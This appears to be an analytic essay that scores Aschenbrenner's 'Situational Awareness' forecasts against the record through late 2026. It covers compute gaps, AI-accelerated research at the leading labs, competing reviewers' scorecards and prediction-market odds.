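The two explanations differ less on claim 5 than one might expect. If rivals stayed close because they had similar compute, a one-year lead takes between 10 and 26 times a rival's effective compute. If they stayed close because compute mattered little or because they shared knowledge, such a lead is even harder to gain by adding chips.

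The United States has about seven times China's AI compute, which implies a lag of 10 months if G is 10 and seven months if G is 26. If strict enforcement of export controls raised the American advantage to twelvefold, as Rhodium Group thinks possible, the lag would be 13 months or nine. National totals are a crude guide because several developers share each country's compute. Still, the country version of claim 5 is close enough to its threshold that American export policy could determine whether it holds.

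### AI that speeds up AI research

The lag formula assumes that everyone's methods improve at the same pace. This would stop being true if the leader's models sped up its research and its rivals had nothing as good. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor G₁ a year and the rival's by a smaller factor G₂, then

yearly growth of the lag, in years = 1 − ln G₂ ÷ ln G₁

How close rivals stay depends on the difference between their speeds of progress. If the leader progresses twice as fast as its rival, ln G₁ is twice ln G₂, and the rival falls six months further behind every year. A two-month lead then becomes a one-year lead in less than two years, even if both have the same number of chips. If everyone speeds up equally, the lag shrinks. Doubling everyone's speed raises G from 10 to 100, and the lag caused by a twofold gap in compute falls from 3.6 months to 1.8.

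METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of how fast one developer is improving its models. From August to October, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

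The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025 its scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. That matters because a speedup from extra chips would be the ordinary effect of R. METR also found that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

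The assessment doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was 1.4-fold. If the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 were real, rivals would be falling behind by three months or more each year. But METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. The public rankings don't show Anthropic pulling away either, since OpenAI matched its November record within about a week.

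Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are also evidence about how much knowledge the labs share, since Anthropic evidently believes that it knows things its rivals don't and that they could use them quickly. If it is right, secrecy is helping to keep rivals behind, as the forecasters expected chips to do, and one leak could end that advantage.

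METR also disagreed with Anthropic about when the speedup became serious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and that Google attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. One would expect this if compute still determined the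 rate of progress.

A month later the lab's message had changed. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its top executives, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have meant something weaker than an end-to-end speedup, or the situation may have changed in a few weeks. An interview is also weaker evidence than a safety report, and a company that has just released new models has reason to sound confident. If both labs are speeding up, that should somewhat reassure anyone who fears a runaway leader, because a speedup shared by several developers doesn't put one of them ahead.

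Developers with the most compute could still gain more from automated research than others, because automated researchers run on chips, a possibility Epoch AI calls a wildcard. A lab with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many copies of its best model on its own research, so the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The main limit on this advantage is that developers sell their best models, so a follower can rent the leader's AI researcher a few months after the leader starts using it, unless the leader keeps it private.

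The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others, signed a joint statement, reprinted by Clark, which says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It also says that competitive pressure discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. Close rivals create that pressure, so companies may be least likely to slow down when they are evenly matched.

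A lag of a few months might also come to mean much more than it does now. In Gan's scenario, going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the top human experts in every field takes 18 months at full speed. The leader needs about 15 months for the first half of that distance and three for the second. When it finishes, a rival that has stayed exactly six months behind has covered less than a third of the distance. Under Claim 5, that would count as a failed forecast, because the lead is only six months. Yet Aschenbrenner was worried about a gap like that when he wrote that a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from much stronger ones.

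## How other people have scored these forecasts

At least six people or groups have graded Aschenbrenner's essays, and most of them agree that he was right about spending and construction. They disagree about revenue, government and China, often because they interpreted the same sentence differently or used different cutoff dates. None has scored whether the developer with the most compute wins.

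### Four reviews of the essays

In June 2025, a year after the essays came out, Nathan Delisle checked their numbers against public data. He treated each forecast as a trend line and measured how far the latest figure was above or below it.

In March 2026, Harris handed the analysis for *How did Leopold do?* to Anthropic's Claude, which searched the web for evidence on each claim. Google's Gemini then criticized the result twice. Harris wrote the prompts and chose the framing.

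Philipp Dubach, who writes about finance and AI, published his review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), in May 2026 and later revised it. He separated the forecasts about technology and infrastructure from those about politics.

In June, a forum user called Edison published *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026), which marked each prediction as on track, wrong, open or pending. Where the essays were ambiguous, Edison graded what a careful reader would have understood in 2024, a stricter standard than the reading easiest to defend in hindsight. Edison also listed in advance the evidence that would change some of the grades.

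| | Delisle, June 2025 | Harris, March 2026 | Dubach, May 2026 | Edison, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters and spending | Spending on track, largest training jobs too small | Investment ahead of forecast | Mostly as forecast | Spending ahead, scaling on track |
| Revenue | Several months behind | $60 billion against a forecast of $100 billion | Google still short of $100 billion | Behind, but no grade |
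| Government project | Not covered | Behind, but not yet due | False, later changed to provisional | Open |
| China and open models | Not covered | Rivalry as forecast, but China innovated and open models thrived | China caught up, though not by theft | Wrong that open models would fade |

### What counts as a cluster

On Aschenbrenner's trend, the largest cluster in June 2025 should have had about 300,000 H100e. Delisle found that the largest training jobs he could verify used 100,000 to 150,000 chips, and concluded that the forecast was running about half an order of magnitude behind. Epoch AI's estimate for New Carlisle that month was 300,000 H100e, almost exactly on the trend. The results differ because Delisle counted only chips publicly tied to one training job, while Epoch AI counted all the chips at a site. Whether Colossus 2 meets the forecast today or falls just short also depends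 on which of these counts is used.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. They stressed that they were very uncertain. On Aschenbrenner's trend, the largest runs would have more than tripled in size over that year. Edison still graded scaling as on track in June, relying on Delisle's year-old audit. Edison would change the grade if the next generation of models fell more than a factor of ten below the trend, or if a major lab gave up on scaling. A developer that started on the trend could go two full years without a larger run before failing the first test.

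AI Prophecy Index, an online ledger that uses AI to help write its assessments, scores these forecasts the most generously. Aschenbrenner expected a $100 billion cluster by about 2028, and the ledger counts it as already built because OpenAI's Stargate program had spent over $100 billion by early 2026. But that money went to several sites, and the largest single site in the world has cost about $47 billion. The same entry notes that nobody knows whether one cluster will reach $100 billion.

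Dubach also credited some forecasts too easily. He agreed with Aschenbrenner that power would limit construction more than chips, citing six-year waits for large gas turbines. Those waits show that power was scarce, but not that it was scarcer than chips, which CNAS found were limiting the worldwide buildout that same month. He also counted as supported a forecast of a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027, which Aschenbrenner had only quoted from the chipmaker AMD. He did so because AMD later repeated the forecast and issued a larger one for 2030, but neither confirms the original.

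### When a near miss counts

Aschenbrenner forecast that one company would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. In March, Harris found $60 billion at best and called this Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. A commenter, Linch, objected that being off by less than a factor of two, with three months still to go, didn't seem that bad. Harris softened the wording ten minutes later.

Edison put OpenAI's revenue at more than $25 billion and Anthropic's at about $20 billion in the spring, and judged the forecast behind schedule by any measure. AI Prophecy Index marked the same forecast as confirmed after adding up the cloud revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, over $270 billion, which includes a great deal of ordinary storage and hosting.

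The forecast could still count as a hit if it is scored by how many months late it is. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's review of recent forecasts. If its revenue doubled every six months, as OpenAI's was doing when Aschenbrenner wrote, it would reach $100 billion around the start of 2027. That is half a year late, and the test for claim 1 allows a year either way.

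### Which date applies

The original version of Dubach's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026) reported that eight technology and infrastructure predictions had come true and eight political ones had proved false. The ones he called false included a voluntary merger of the labs and trillions of dollars from Congress, neither of which was due before 2027 or 2028. By August he was calling the political verdict provisional. The evidence in both versions stops on May 21, so he had changed only how he treated deadlines that hadn't arrived. Harris and Edison had treated the forecast of a government project as undecided from the start, as the test for claim 2 does.

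The cutoff also affects the grade on export controls. Dubach judged that they had loosened, contrary to Aschenbrenner's expectation, because the government had scrapped a worldwide rule on chip exports in May 2025 and later allowed H200 sales to China. He was right in May 2026, but the June action against Anthropic's models and the November rule on rented chips have since made the record mixed.

Dubach explains the split by arguing that dated forecasts work for regular processes, such as scaling curves and total spending, and fail for elections and coalitions. The rule of thumb is sensible, but it doesn't explain why Aschenbrenner's worry that China would outbuild the United States, which was largely about construction, has been wrong so far.

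### How to read the forecasts about China

The essays make several claims about China, and each grader chose a different one. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a November 2026 New Yorker article in which Stephen Witt lists the prediction that Chinese spies would target AI companies among those that have come true. AI Prophecy Index tracked the stronger claim that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. In April it left that claim unresolved because no public evidence showed that anyone had stolen a frontier model's weights, although a court had convicted a man of stealing chip secrets from Google. Dubach argued that Chinese developers had caught up through published papers and reverse engineering, which better security at American labs would not have prevented.

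In the comments on Harris's review, a reader called huw argued that there was no arms race, because Chinese labs only distilled other models and China had yet to make a capable chip. Harris posted a reply from Claude, which called this too strong and cited DeepSeek's original designs and both governments' talk of a strategic contest. Another commenter, JoshYou, thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, but he saw little sign of a national push for scale. He said the Chinese government was hindering these companies by discouraging H200 imports. The record on Chinese compute and spending best supports JoshYou's view.

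Edison rated only one prediction "wrong", that open models would fade while secret algorithms gave American labs a lasting advantage. Edison put the best Chinese models three to six months behind. A commenter replied that this was a miss but not a clear one, because investors were still putting large sums into the closed labs. Edison agreed that the first half of the prediction could be wrong and the second half right, since open models might survive without removing the leaders' advantage. The verdict holds for the first half, because Aschenbrenner expected open models to survive a couple of years behind, and every estimate of the lag is much shorter than that.

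Edison would reopen the question if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models. Edison would also reopen it given proof that much of open models' performance came from distillation, if labs then found a lasting way to block it. American labs are now trying to block distillation, so the second condition could matter as early as 2027.

### Scores for forecasters in general

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that things they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

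In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most of his panel, but models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. His only overestimate may be revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion a year for the frontier companies by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports better results for the forecasters it covers. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. They were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill but fairly close on the others. These were different people from the forecasters Todd scored, and they had to forecast only to the end of 2025. Many of the forecasts Todd scored ran through 2026, so errors about the rate of progress had more time to grow.

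AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Todd's. It tracks what it calls the loudest predictions, and of the five it had settled by mid-August, only one had come true. The misses include predictions that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The ledger counts a forecast as a miss if it is late, whereas Todd asks how late it was.

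Scores also depend on how partial hits are counted. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, has scored 69 of them. Of these, 48 percent were correct, or 57 percent if each partial hit counts as half.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, found that progress on its quantitative measures had reached about 65 percent of the pace they predicted. They raised this to 75 percent in July. The February figure would have been higher if they had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. For METR's time horizons, progress was at 66 percent of the forecast pace when measured against their published curve, which was wrong, and at 104 percent when measured against a typical run of the model behind it.

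### The odds of a trillion-dollar cluster

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on the answers to questions, and the price of a bet serves as a rough probability. The odds on its question *$1T AI training cluster before 2031?* were 63 percent on September 20, 2024, 58 percent on November 2, 2025, and 65 percent on February 7, 2026.

The answer is yes if, before 2031, the computers and buildings used to train one model are worth $1 trillion in nominal dollars after depreciation. The computers must be networked but don't have to synchronize at every step, so training across several sites would qualify. The cost of power plants doesn't count, which could decide the bet. By Aschenbrenner's own arithmetic, 100 million H100e would cost about $830 billion before any new power plants, so his cluster could be built on time and the answer could still be no.

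Traders gave much lower odds on the power forecast for the same year. The Manifold market *100GW AI training run before 2031?* stood at 37 percent on April 8, 2025. One trader called 100 GW "bonkers" because the energy efficiency of chips doubles about every three years. At current prices, a trillion-dollar cluster would draw about a quarter of that power.

Manifold's market on the 2028 forecast, *$100B AI training cluster before 2029?*, stood at 83 percent on July 12, 2025. It has the same rules as the trillion-dollar market. Manifold's question on a government project, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, is much stricter. It requires at least 200 researchers at a secure site, a focus on national security and a trillion dollars spent on compute before the market closes. Aschenbrenner didn't expect the trillion-dollar cluster until 2030. Traders complained that the bar was very high,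 but the odds were still 40 percent on December 16, 2024.

The trillion-dollar question had only 24 traders in February, and most of this year's construction news came after that. Sixty-five percent looks too high given the sites planned for 2028, and a developer would also have to use nearly all of that hardware to train a single model.

### Who does the grading

Most of these graders had a view before they started. The essays had influenced Harris's thinking about AI, Edison runs a website that publishes the scorecard, and Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work. They disclosed this, which helps readers allow for any bias. Todd had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he showed where his own numbers were wrong.

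The reviews are less independent than they look. Edison relied on Delisle for scaling and on Harris for revenue, and used Claude to gather evidence, as Harris had. When huw challenged the verdict on China, Harris admitted having no developed view and let Claude answer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also has a commercial interest in the matter. Someone who knows the subject can catch an AI grader's mistakes, but some have got through. AI Prophecy Index, for example, gives about 5 GW as the eventual target for the Abilene site, more than twice the size of even the expansion that OpenAI dropped.

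Investment returns are also a poor measure of these forecasts, because a fund can lose billions in a month without the forecasts about clusters becoming any less accurate. In his May review, Dubach called the performance of the trades Aschenbrenner had described a provisional verdict on his ideas, and noted that the bets on chips had worked. In July, Aschenbrenner's fund lost about $35 billion, and nightsky81 (2026), in *nightsky81's Shortform*, relayed a CNBC report that it had to sell its public stocks to the investment firm Citadel. In late November the fund was still up 88.5 percent for the year, according to Varun.

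### Whether compute decides the race

Graders tend to choose claims that come with a number and a date. Edison acknowledged this bias and thought the strategic claims might matter more. All four predictions Witt listed had come true, but he left out the predictions about the government project and AGI.

Delisle said his audit didn't cover whether more infrastructure would bring proportionally better models. Todd scored the pace of progress and the size of revenues, but not which company would lead. Edison came closer, arguing that if others can cheaply copy a capable model, concentrated compute gives a country less power than the essays assumed. But Edison inferred this from the failure of the open-model forecast and didn't grade it.

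AI Prophecy Index comes closest to scoring one of these forecasts directly. It lists a prediction that the size of the compute lead will decide the race between the United States and China, and that a lead of six months to two years could bring military dominance. The Index marks the prediction as unresolved, partly on the grounds that the compute gap is classified. However, public estimates exist for both the chip gap and the lag between the two countries' models, so anyone can already compare the two. The military part of the prediction can't be tested yet.
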